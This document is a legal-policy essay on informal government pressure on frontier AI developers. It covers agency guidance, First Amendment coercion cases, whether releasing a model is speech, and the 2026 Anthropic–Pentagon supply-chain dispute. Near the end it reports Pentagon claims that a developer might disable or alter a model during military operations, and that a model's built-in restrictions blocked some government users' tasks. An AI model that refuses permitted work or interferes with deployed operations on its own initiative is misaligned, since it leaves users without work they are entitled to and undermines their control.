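The June letter only partly fits Pollack's idea of a shakedown. The government imposed the harm first and negotiated afterwards. But in a shakedown as he defines it, officials also demand concessions that have little to do with the stated problem. In June they mostly demanded better safeguards for a model whose safeguards they thought inadequate. Even a sensible demand, though, can leave the company no practical way to contest it.

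### Why firms follow advice that does not bind them

Agencies can often get what they want without a step as drastic as a shutdown. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, examines why firms follow guidance, meaning an agency's advice or interpretation that lacks the force of law. Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017. About a quarter worked in federal agencies and nearly half in industry, and most of the others came from unions and non-profit groups. He found interviewees by asking people with experience of guidance to suggest others, who suggested others in turn. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, but almost half of the interviewees were experts on either the Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The study can therefore show how the pressure works,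 but not how common it is across the government.

Parrillo found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, though this varies a lot between industries. The pressure is especially strong where a firm needs approval before it can sell a product. A former senior FDA official gave two rules for getting a drug approved: "first, find out what FDA wants" and "second, do it and don't argue". An agency doesn't have to threaten a refusal, because it can keep asking questions while a competitor gets ahead. Carmakers cannot ship a new model without a certificate, and a former environmental official said they could sue over a five-year delay but not over a delay of one or two years. Paper mills push back harder, because a mill that applies on time for a new permit can keep operating under its old one.

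Firms also follow guidance to stay on good terms with an agency they deal with constantly. Banks are the clearest example. Examiners visit them regularly, the rules are too complicated to follow perfectly, and a bank wants the benefit of the doubt when an examiner finds a mistake. "If you lose the trust of the agency, nothing else matters," a former Federal Reserve official used to tell banks. Agencies sometimes support one another. In one case, a banking regulator refused to let a bank grow until the bank settled a dispute with the consumer finance bureau.

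A firm's own staff can add to the pressure. Many large companies now employ compliance officers, who tend to care more about what an agency wants than about whether the agency can legally require it. Firms also worry about punishment if an agency later decides they have broken the underlying law. A drug company executive said her firm multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage it would do.

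Parrillo believes officials usually don't set out to coerce anyone. The pressure comes mostly from the powers Congress gave the agency, and it works whatever the officials intend. He therefore blames the structure of regulation more than the people who write guidance.

Some of this applies to frontier AI. Under EO 14409, a developer needs no approval to release a model, but the threat of an export licence requirement can have a similar effect to requiring approval. Like a carmaker, a developer loses ground to its rivals every week it waits for officials. There are also few frontier developers, and each will soon want to release another model, so a company that ignores the White House now will probably need its goodwill within the year.

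The comparison is limited because Parrillo studied general guidance, mostly in writing, while officials made their June requests privately to one company at a time. His finding of good faith doesn't apply either, because the officials who asked OpenAI to limit its launch wanted it to comply. His point about intent may be more relevant to the evaluators at CAISI, who may only want to report a measurement. Even so, a developer that knows how other officials used the last bad result could delay its release.

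### Contracts, access, investigations and lawsuits

Apart from export control, the government's most obvious leverage is that it buys AI. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. Pollack wrote that as of September 2026, months after a district judge had sided with Anthropic, the company was still missing from the list of AI firms approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. According to HSF Kramer, the government has also proposed contract terms that would let it use any AI it buys for all lawful government purposes. These measures don't directly concern model releases, but a developer that has large federal contracts, or hopes to win some, has a reason to avoid a fight with the White House over a few weeks' delay. No public account of the GPT-5.6 talks mentions contracts, so it is unclear whether they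 affected OpenAI's decision.

Officials also have some control over a developer's first customers, because EO 14409 gives them a say in choosing its trusted partners. If they are slow to agree, the developer loses early sales and feedback. An analysis published by Mondaq (2026), a website for legal commentary, advised operators of critical infrastructure to approach the agencies early and position themselves to be chosen. A developer that refused to take part might therefore disappoint some of its largest customers. The analysis concluded that participation could be "closer to de facto mandatory", partly because staying out might attract national security scrutiny.

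An investigation is a slower threat. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, could ask whether a developer had misled customers about its safeguards, and an unfavourable safety finding would give investigators a starting point. The investigation could harm the developer even if it found nothing. A former official at the Securities and Exchange Commission called the start of one of its investigations "a disaster from the word 'go'". A former head of civil enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency told Parrillo that companies settled partly because a case distracted their best staff.

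Bad publicity can cost a company more than the penalty. Parrillo reviewed studies of how far a company's share price falls when news of an investigation breaks. In cases of accounting fraud, the fall was about seven times as large as the penalties, damages and settlements that followed. In environmental cases, it roughly matched those costs. The difference seems to depend on whether the company has harmed the people it does business with, who may then stop trusting it. By this logic, a finding that a model leaks customers' data should hurt a developer more than a finding that it helps criminals attack strangers, though the second flaw may be more dangerous.

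This threat is easy to overstate. Parrillo listed FTC consumer protection among the areas where firms feel relatively little pressure to follow guidance. But he also found that enforcement is a stronger threat in industries with a few highly visible companies, and frontier AI is such an industry.

Liability puts pressure on developers to comply even if no official intends it to. Suppose evaluators warn that a safeguard doesn't work, the developer releases the model anyway, and someone exploits the flaw to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers would cite the warning as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A healthcare lawyer told Parrillo that ignoring guidance is a "bad fact" when prosecutors are trying to prove criminal intent. Others said that an FDA warning letter can lead to class actions and suits by state attorneys general. There is little data on how much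 these suits cost.

Liability is the easiest of these pressures to defend because it gives a developer a reason to take accurate warnings seriously. It works best when the warning is specific. If a report explains how to get past a safeguard, the developer can see what needs fixing, and a jury can later see what was left unfixed. A call about an undescribed "national security threat", like the one Anthropic says it received, is not very useful to either.

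### What a refusal might cost

A developer can use the drug company's method, multiplying probability by damage, to decide when it should comply. Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a model for 30 days, and each day of delay costs it $10 million in profit (all figures in this example are invented). Waiting then costs $300 million.

If the developer launches anyway, officials may force it to shut the model down. A day of shutdown costs more than a day of delay because customers have come to depend on the model. For example, if a shutdown cost $20 million a day for 100 days, plus $1 billion in future profit from customers who left permanently, the developer would lose $3 billion.

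If *p* is the chance that refusing leads to a shutdown, the expected cost of refusing is *p* × $3 billion. This equals the $300 million cost of waiting when *p* is 10%. If the developer thinks the chance of a shutdown is higher than that, it should wait. At 20%, for example, refusing has an expected cost of $600 million, twice the cost of waiting.

The developer might hope that a court would end the shutdown early. The table shows how much that would help, and what happens if the developer could also lose federal contracts by refusing.

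| Invented scenario | Expected cost if a shutdown happens | Chance of shutdown at which waiting becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| No help from a court | $3 billion | 10% |
| 90% chance that a court ends the shutdown after 50 days | $2.1 billion | About 14% |
| 90% chance that a court ends the shutdown after 5 days | $1.29 billion | About 23% |
| No help from a court, and refusing also brings a 20% chance of losing $500 million in federal contracts | $3 billion, plus $100 million expected from refusing | About 7% |

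A strong legal case does little for the developer if the ruling comes late. Even a certain win after 50 days would raise the break-even chance only to 15%. A faster ruling would help more, but the developer would still lose the customers who leave in the first few days. Smaller threats also add up. The risk to federal contracts lowers the break-even chance from 10% to about 7%.

The result depends on the length of the delay. If officials asked for 90 days, waiting would cost $900 million, and the developer should refuse unless it thought the chance of a shutdown was above 30%. The real episodes of June 2026 were shorter than in the example. OpenAI delayed its broad launch by 13 days, and Fable was offline for about 18. With the same invented daily costs and $1 billion loss from customers leaving, the break-even chance of a shutdown is again just under 10%.

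Strictly, *p* should be how much refusing raises the chance of a shutdown. Cooperation doesn't remove the risk. The government helped Anthropic test Fable and then restricted it anyway. A developer that expects the same treatment whatever it does has less reason to wait, but one that shares the officials' concerns gets time to fix the model for its $300 million. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the Anthropic shutdown, so it could hardly have thought another one unlikely.

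### Whether agencies should govern by threat

Lawyers disagreed about this kind of pressure long before frontier AI. Lars Noah, a law professor, criticised it in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997), which, in Parrillo's summary, describes how agencies use various kinds of pressure to impose demands that go beyond the law. In later work on the FDA, Noah argued that the agency had used its control over licences to win concessions and so expand its power beyond what Congress allowed. He considered the problem "intractable" because such broad discretion is hard to control. One reason is that when a company gives in, there is no order for a judge to examine.

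In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued that informal agency threats are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. If an agency writes a binding rule at that stage, it may lock a mistake into law for years. If it does nothing, the public has no say while the industry takes shape. A threat lets the agency influence companies' behaviour now and change its mind later. Wu conceded that informal methods are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

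Wu's definition of a threat covers warning letters, official speeches and private meetings in which an agency gives at least some warning that it may act, but not studies or reports. A CAISI report on a model's hacking skills would therefore not be a threat, but a request to delay the model would become one if an official hinted at export controls.

One of his examples was a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 to end the investigation without admitting wrongdoing.

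Jerry Brito (2014), then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* that the same case showed what was wrong with Wu's theory. He noted that the FCC had acted against the company without first making Powell's principles into a rule, and that courts later found it had no authority to impose requirements of that kind. He also rejected Wu's choice between making law and doing nothing, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and abandon it later. In an emergency, the APA allows it to make a rule quickly. Brito compared Wu's argument to the "ticking bomb" defence of torture, which uses a rare emergency to justify a dangerous general practice.

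Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions well, since models' abilities change within months and officials have little experience to guide them. It also weakens one of Brito's objections. The FCC could study blocked internet calls for a year without much harm, but if a public model does help people break into computer networks, the damage may come before an inquiry gets underway. In that case, a short hold while evaluators check the model is easier to defend than Powell's speech was.

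Brito's point about gathering facts still has force, however. The government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch and could have raised its concerns then. Wu's argument works best if officials use the time they gain to learn and then replace the threat with a public rule. The administration lifted the June restrictions within three weeks, but it kept the August framework secret and could still reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises.

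## How courts tell persuasion from coercion

The First Amendment forbids the government from using threats to suppress speech. The Supreme Court explained the basic difference between a threat and persuasion in 1963 and repeated it in 2024, but a person with a good claim of coercion can still fail to get any relief in court.

### The Rhode Island book commission

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a commission to educate the public about obscene publications and recommend prosecutions. It could not ban a book or fine anyone. The Supreme Court reviewed the commission's informal methods in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963).

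The commission voted on which publications were "objectionable" for readers under 18 and notified distributors on official stationery. By 1960 it had listed more than 100, including the novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. The commission typically thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation, reminded it of the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions, and told it that the police had the lists too. In one notice it wrote that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity" of a referral to the state's attorney general.

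A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what Silverstein had done. The firm stopped filling orders, collected unsold copies from shops and sent them back to the publishers. According to the testimony, it did so to avoid "some sort of a court action".

Four publishers sued. The state replied that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could legally ignore. The Court accepted that Silverstein was "free" in this sense but looked at what had happened in practice. Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The commission had phrased its notices almost as orders, the police had followed up on them, and the books had disappeared from sale.

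Brennan also objected that working informally let the commission avoid having to prove at a trial that a book was obscene, as a prosecutor would have had to do. The commission listed books without a hearing, an explanation or any court review, and the attorney general conceded that several of them were not legally obscene. Adults also lost access to the books, although the commission was supposedly protecting the young.

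The ruling still lets law enforcement officers talk privately to a distributor if they are genuinely trying to help it obey the law. Justice Tom Clark, who agreed with the result, thought the commission could still publish its findings, send them to distributors and ask prosecutors to act. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented but would have allowed much the same activities if the commission stopped exaggerating its authority. Neither opinion binds later courts, but both distinguish publishing a finding from using it to threaten someone.

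### The family viewing hour

In the 1970s informal pressure produced an industry-wide rule. Congressional committees had pressed the FCC to do something about sex and violence on television, and its chairman, Richard Wiley, met network executives in late 1974 and urged them to act. The FCC adopted no rule, but in 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters added a "family viewing" policy to its code, which reserved the early evening for programmes suitable for a general family audience.

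Writers and producers sued, and in *Writers Guild of America, West v. FCC* (1976) Warren Ferguson, a federal judge in Los Angeles, ruled that the FCC's pressure had violated the First Amendment because, in his view, it had replaced the broadcasters' independent decision. He had no objection to a broadcaster deciding for itself to keep violence out of the early evening.

An appeals court vacated the judgment in 1979 because it thought the writers should have taken their complaint against the FCC to the agency first. The case is therefore useful as an example but has no force as a precedent.

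### The National Rifle Association's case

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA) endorsed for its members. The policy broke New York law by covering some intentional crimes, and the NRA had promoted it without the necessary licence. The NRA conceded that the insurance was illegal. It sued over what Vullo did after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018.

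According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, 13 days after the shooting. She described technical violations common among insurers, some of them unrelated to the NRA. She said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

In April she sent guidance to insurers and banks, encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". In a press release the same day, she urged them to join the companies that had already cut those ties. Lloyd's and two other firms later settled with her department. They paid fines totalling $13.3 million and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones.

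In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, which thought Vullo had simply been doing her job. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech.

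None of Vullo's defences worked. Although the insurance was illegal, she could not use that as leverage against the NRA's advocacy. She had offered Lloyd's leniency, but an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. She was regulating insurance rather than speech, but the NRA plausibly claimed that she aimed to weaken its advocacy by cutting off the services it relied on.

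The justices had to assume the NRA's account was true, because Vullo had asked the courts to dismiss the case before either side gathered evidence. Sotomayor noted that the evidence might later show the allegations were false. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

### How the four factors work

Many federal appeals courts use a four-factor test (Willamette Law Online, 2023). Judges consider the official's word choice and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority over the conduct, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. No single factor decides a case. The Supreme Court called such considerations "helpful guideposts". Justice Neil Gorsuch added that the Second Circuit had erred partly by breaking its analysis into separate parts.

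Two cases with opposite results show how courts apply the factors. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to stop sex ads on the classifieds site Backpage. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. This time he wrote to Visa and Mastercard and told them to stop letting people use their cards to buy ads on Backpage. In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, a federal appeals court held that this was coercion (Posner, 2015).

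The other case began in 2021, when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon's chief executive about *The Truth About COVID-19*, a book she considered misleading. She asked the company to review its algorithms so that they would stop directing customers to the book. The book's authors and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who wrote the foreword, sued to make her retract the letter. In *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren*, appeals judges Watford and Bennett (2023) agreed with a lower court that the plaintiffs were not entitled to a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while a case continues.

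Dart's tone counted against him. He told the card companies to "cease and desist", and his office boasted in a press release that his "demand" had compelled them to act. Judge Paul Watford wrote that Warren's letter "requested, but did not demand" changes, as quoted in MediaPost's *Court Sides With Sen. Warren In Battle Over Anti-Vax Book*. But polite wording does not always protect an official. Vullo's letters only "encouraged" companies to review their ties with the NRA, and the Second Circuit found her tone even-handed. But the Supreme Court read the letters in light of what she had allegedly told Lloyd's in private.

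Authority matters because people find it harder to ignore someone who can punish them. Sotomayor's example was a strongly worded letter to a local group, which would have more effect coming from the federal prosecutor in Manhattan than from a school board in another state. Vullo could investigate insurers, bring charges and settle for large fines, whereas Warren had no direct regulatory power over Amazon. An official who lacks the necessary power can still coerce someone by threatening to involve another official who has it. Dart lost even though any prosecution of the card companies would have come from other agencies, and the Rhode Island commission could only refer cases to a prosecutor.

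Recipients do not always admit that they felt threatened. Visa said in an affidavit that it had never perceived a threat from Sheriff Dart. Judge Posner gave this little weight, since an executive would hardly admit to being afraid of the sheriff. A Visa employee had written in an internal message that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". Visa and Mastercard both cut off Backpage within days of Dart's letter, although they had not done so after complaints from private citizens.

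Amazon's reaction was much harder to interpret. The authors argued that it had refused to advertise their book because of the letter, but there was no evidence that it had advertised the book before. The judges thought Amazon was more likely worried about its reputation than about being sued, according to the ruling's text as reproduced by Universal Hub. A company's reaction is only evidence of what a reasonable recipient would have understood. Posner pointed out that a threat is unlawful even if the recipient ignores it.

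The Second Circuit called the mention of adverse consequences perhaps the most important factor. One of Dart's staff had suggested sending the companies "reminders" of their own potential liability, and Dart went on to cite the federal money-laundering statute. His communications director then told Visa that the tone of the next day's press conference would depend on whether it cut ties with Backpage. In *Penthouse v. Meese*, a 1991 case about convenience stores that sold pornographic magazines, another appeals court doubted that officials violate anyone's rights when they criticise or embarrass a business without threatening a sanction.

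Even clear coercion does not automatically violate the First Amendment, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate opinion in the NRA's case. Governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law, so a court must also ask how the pressure harmed someone's speech. The harm was obvious in Rhode Island, where the commission got books taken off the shelves.

Insurance isn't speech, so Jackson thought the NRA's case might work better as a retaliation claim. The NRA would have to show that its advocacy was a substantial motive for Vullo's actions, and Vullo could still win by proving she would have done the same anyway. Jackson's point could matter a great deal for AI if courts decide that releasing a model is not speech.

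### Proving that the government caused the harm

The person whose speech is removed is often someone other than the party officials pressured. In 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies over posts about COVID-19 and elections that social media companies had removed or made less visible. Five social media users joined the suit.

A White House official, annoyed with Facebook, wrote that colleagues were "considering our options on what to do about it". White House spokespeople also raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and the statute that limits platforms' liability for users' posts. A district judge ordered officials to stop pressing platforms to remove posts, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of the order.

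In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), six Supreme Court justices threw out the order without deciding whether anyone had coerced the companies. They ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff must show an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court order against the defendant would probably fix. The companies had restricted the posts, but the plaintiffs had not sued them.

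The companies also had their own reasons for restricting posts. Facebook announced stricter rules on COVID-19 misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began discussing the subject with it. Several times, companies told officials that a post the officials had complained about did not break the rules. Justice Amy Coney Barrett therefore refused to attribute every removal to the government. Each plaintiff had to show that a specific official had pressed a specific company about a topic, and that the company had then restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic.

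Because the plaintiffs wanted to prevent future pressure, they also had to show that they were likely to be harmed again. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, came closest to linking her past restrictions to the White House. But the intense contacts of 2021 had mostly died down by the time she sued, so she could not show that future harm was likely. Barrett noted that tracing past injuries would have been the decisive issue if the plaintiffs had asked for compensation instead.

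Timing is therefore some of the best evidence a plaintiff can have. The publishers in Rhode Island could show that Silverstein pulled their books after receiving notices, and Backpage that the card companies dropped it within days of the sheriff's letter. If officials directly asked a developer to delay a model, the developer could also prove that government pressure caused the delay more easily than its customers could, because they would have to rule out the developer's own judgement as the cause.

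The Supreme Court let the publishers sue in 1963 partly because a distributor that loses a few titles has little reason to fight, while a publisher may lose its whole investment in a book. The difference in stakes was even greater for Backpage, which had revenue of $135 million in 2014, while Visa and Mastercard together had more than $22 billion. Dropping a small customer made more business sense for the card companies than arguing with a sheriff.

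### Why a good claim may bring no remedy

After its 2024 victory, the NRA returned to the lower courts and lost when the Second Circuit granted Vullo qualified immunity in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025). This doctrine protects an official from paying damages unless the right in question was "clearly established" when the official acted, so that any reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful.

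The judges agreed that the 1963 case had clearly established the general ban on coercion, but they wanted a precedent closer to Vullo's conduct. In the earlier binding cases, officials had pressured a speaker or someone who carried the speaker's message, such as a book distributor or a billboard company, while Vullo had pressured insurers about insurance. The judges admitted that the Backpage case was a "closer call", but distinguished it because Dart had directly stopped people from buying ads. They added that their own court had thought Vullo's conduct lawful in 2022, so it would be odd to expect her to have known better in 2018.

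The ruling ended the NRA's lawsuit more than seven years after it was filed, before anyone could question Vullo or the insurers under oath about the meeting at Lloyd's. On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

The libertarian Cato Institute's commentary *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* criticises the Second Circuit for granting Vullo immunity merely because no earlier case had nearly identical facts. The criticism is persuasive because Sotomayor had written that the Court was only reaffirming the rule from 1963. The usual argument for immunity is that officials should have fair warning before they must personally pay damages. Officials have had that warning since May 2024 for conduct like Vullo's, but an official who uses a new kind of pressure could still claim immunity.

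Immunity protects officials from damages but not from court orders to stop the pressure. After *Murthy*, though, a plaintiff who wants such an order must show that the pressure is likely to continue or return. Someone harmed by a single episode that has ended may therefore get neither remedy.

Suing federal officials for damages is harder still. The NRA sued under Section 1983, a statute that covers people acting under state law. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against them for First Amendment retaliation.

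### Whether the test is too vague

Critics have complained since 1963 that officials cannot tell what the law allows. Justice Clark accused the majority in the Rhode Island case of dropping "a demolition bomb" on the commission without saying what might be left of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) still describes the courts' task as drawing "fine lines" between convincing and coercing. Judges can also reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, as when all nine justices disagreed with the three appeals judges who thought the NRA had no case against Vullo.

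Plaintiffs complain that coercion is too hard to prove. NetChoice, a technology industry group, wrote that the ruling for Warren added to a growing body of cases that make it so, although it thought the judges were probably right under the standard they used. The title of law professor Eric Goldman's *Another Jawboning Case Fails in the Ninth Circuit* reflects the same pattern.

The plaintiffs' clearest wins have depended on documents. The Rhode Island publishers had the commission's notices, and Backpage had the sheriff's letter, his staff's memo and Visa's internal messages. An official who makes the same threat by phone may leave no such evidence. Sotomayor recognised part of this problem when she wrote that voters are an especially poor check on threats made behind closed doors.

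The main reply is that officials need to be free to speak. Sotomayor wrote that government "could barely function otherwise", and that an official may criticise views forcefully in the hope that others will follow. If courts treated every request from a powerful official as a threat, a regulator could not safely warn a company about a real danger.

Coercion would be easier to identify if courts required an explicit threat, but officials would learn to hint instead. Under the current test, courts can find that a hint was coercive, though usually long after the company has given in.

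Officials who only want to warn companies can reduce the uncertainty by saying that they won't reward or punish them for how they respond. When the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency passed on reports of election misinformation, it typically told social media companies that it would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", based on how they used the information. The appeals court in *Murthy* found that the agency had probably not coerced anyone, but thought it had "significantly encouraged" the companies' decisions and included it in the order. The Supreme Court never decided whether such encouragement is unlawful.

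## Whether a request to delay a model release counts as coercion

A developer that claims officials coerced it into delaying a release must show that they threatened it and suppressed speech. It is arguable whether the request that delayed GPT-5.6 was a threat, and still unsettled whether it suppressed speech. In the closest litigated dispute, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, two courts issued opposite rulings within a month, and neither decided whether a model is speech.

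### Whether releasing a model is speech

The most useful cases for developers come from an earlier fight over export licences. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon, and it told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish a program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The opinion is not a precedent, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they decided it.

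*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still precedent, though it binds courts in only four states. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but he needed one to post such code on his website. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

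This reasoning applies less well to a model's weights. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way. The judges in Bernstein's case left open whether even object code was expressive. Customers of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 also never received the weights. A developer that publishes its weights for researchers to study therefore has a better claim under these cases than one that only sells access to its model.

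A developer that sells access could rely instead on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that social media companies make expressive choices when they decide which posts to show, much as newspaper editors do. AI developers also make choices about content when they train a model to prefer some answers, refuse others and follow written principles. But the Court did not consider feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted in a separate opinion that a company is expressing itself if it leaves the decisions to an AI system. A developer shapes a model's general character but does not choose, or even foresee, most of what it writes.

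The main argument against First Amendment protection is that a frontier model is a tool. When the model finds a flaw in a browser and writes code to exploit it, the code matters because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. Officials could make the same argument about a model with "Mythos-like" hacking skills.

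A federal judge in Florida was also sceptical that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Her ruling is weak authority because she made it early in the case and left herself room to change her mind.

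If a court treated the release of a model as fully protected speech, a compelled delay would be a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed publication would harm national security.

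Courts are more likely to treat a model as partly expressive but let the government restrict its dangerous functions. A restriction would then have to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without burdening much more speech than necessary. A short delay to test a model's hacking skills might well meet that standard. A shutdown that also stopped people from using Fable to write essays would be harder to defend, particularly if officials could have restricted its cyber functions alone.

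### What remains if release is only conduct

If releasing a model is no more expressive than selling a car, officials who pressure a developer to delay a release do not by that act alone suppress speech. A First Amendment claim would then need some other speech that officials were trying to stop or punish.

If officials delayed a model's release because its developer had criticised the president, the developer could sue over the retaliation. The Supreme Court's ruling for the NRA allows such a claim, since that dispute was over insurance but the speech at stake was the NRA's advocacy. The developer would also have a claim if officials asked it to withhold a research paper or a report on the model's flaws, because both are clearly speech.

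Motive is hard to prove. No public evidence suggests that officials delayed GPT-5.6 because of OpenAI's opinions. The June shutdown invites more suspicion because Anthropic had fought the administration for months beforehand, but Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard it can be to tell a security concern from a grudge.

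### Anthropic v. Department of War

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use its model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

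Judge Rita Lin treated this account of the meeting as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which also describes what followed. On February 26, Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

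The formal designation followed on March 3. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned in it that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But on March 4 he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Department of War sent two letters under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product.

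#### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, without a trial. For its retaliation claim, the company had to show that protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's response and that the response would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

The government argued that a position in contract talks is not speech. Lin disagreed, citing the Supreme Court's rejection of a similar defence in the NRA's case. In her view, Anthropic was speaking when it explained its limits and the reasons for them to the public and, privately, to the department.

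Much of the evidence of motive came from officials' own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the same restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the department had given Anthropic a security clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

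Lin also thought the punishment went far beyond any security need. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. They no longer defended Michael's warning that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation, because the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to models after the department deployed them. Lin also ruled for Anthropic on due process and under the Administrative Procedure Act.

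Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). He added that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lin, for her part, had written that the department could choose another supplier. They disagreed mainly about what else the department could do to a company that refused.

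#### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the second statute while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

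On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that excluding Claude had harmed the company, but he could "discern no causal connection between the two" (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had advocated AI safety since its founding, and it had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

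The majority also found a real security concern. Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes blocked tasks for government users, and its use in a military operation abroad had led to a dispute, according to excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026). Lin had seen much less cause for concern in similar incidents. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude but done nothing to stop it.

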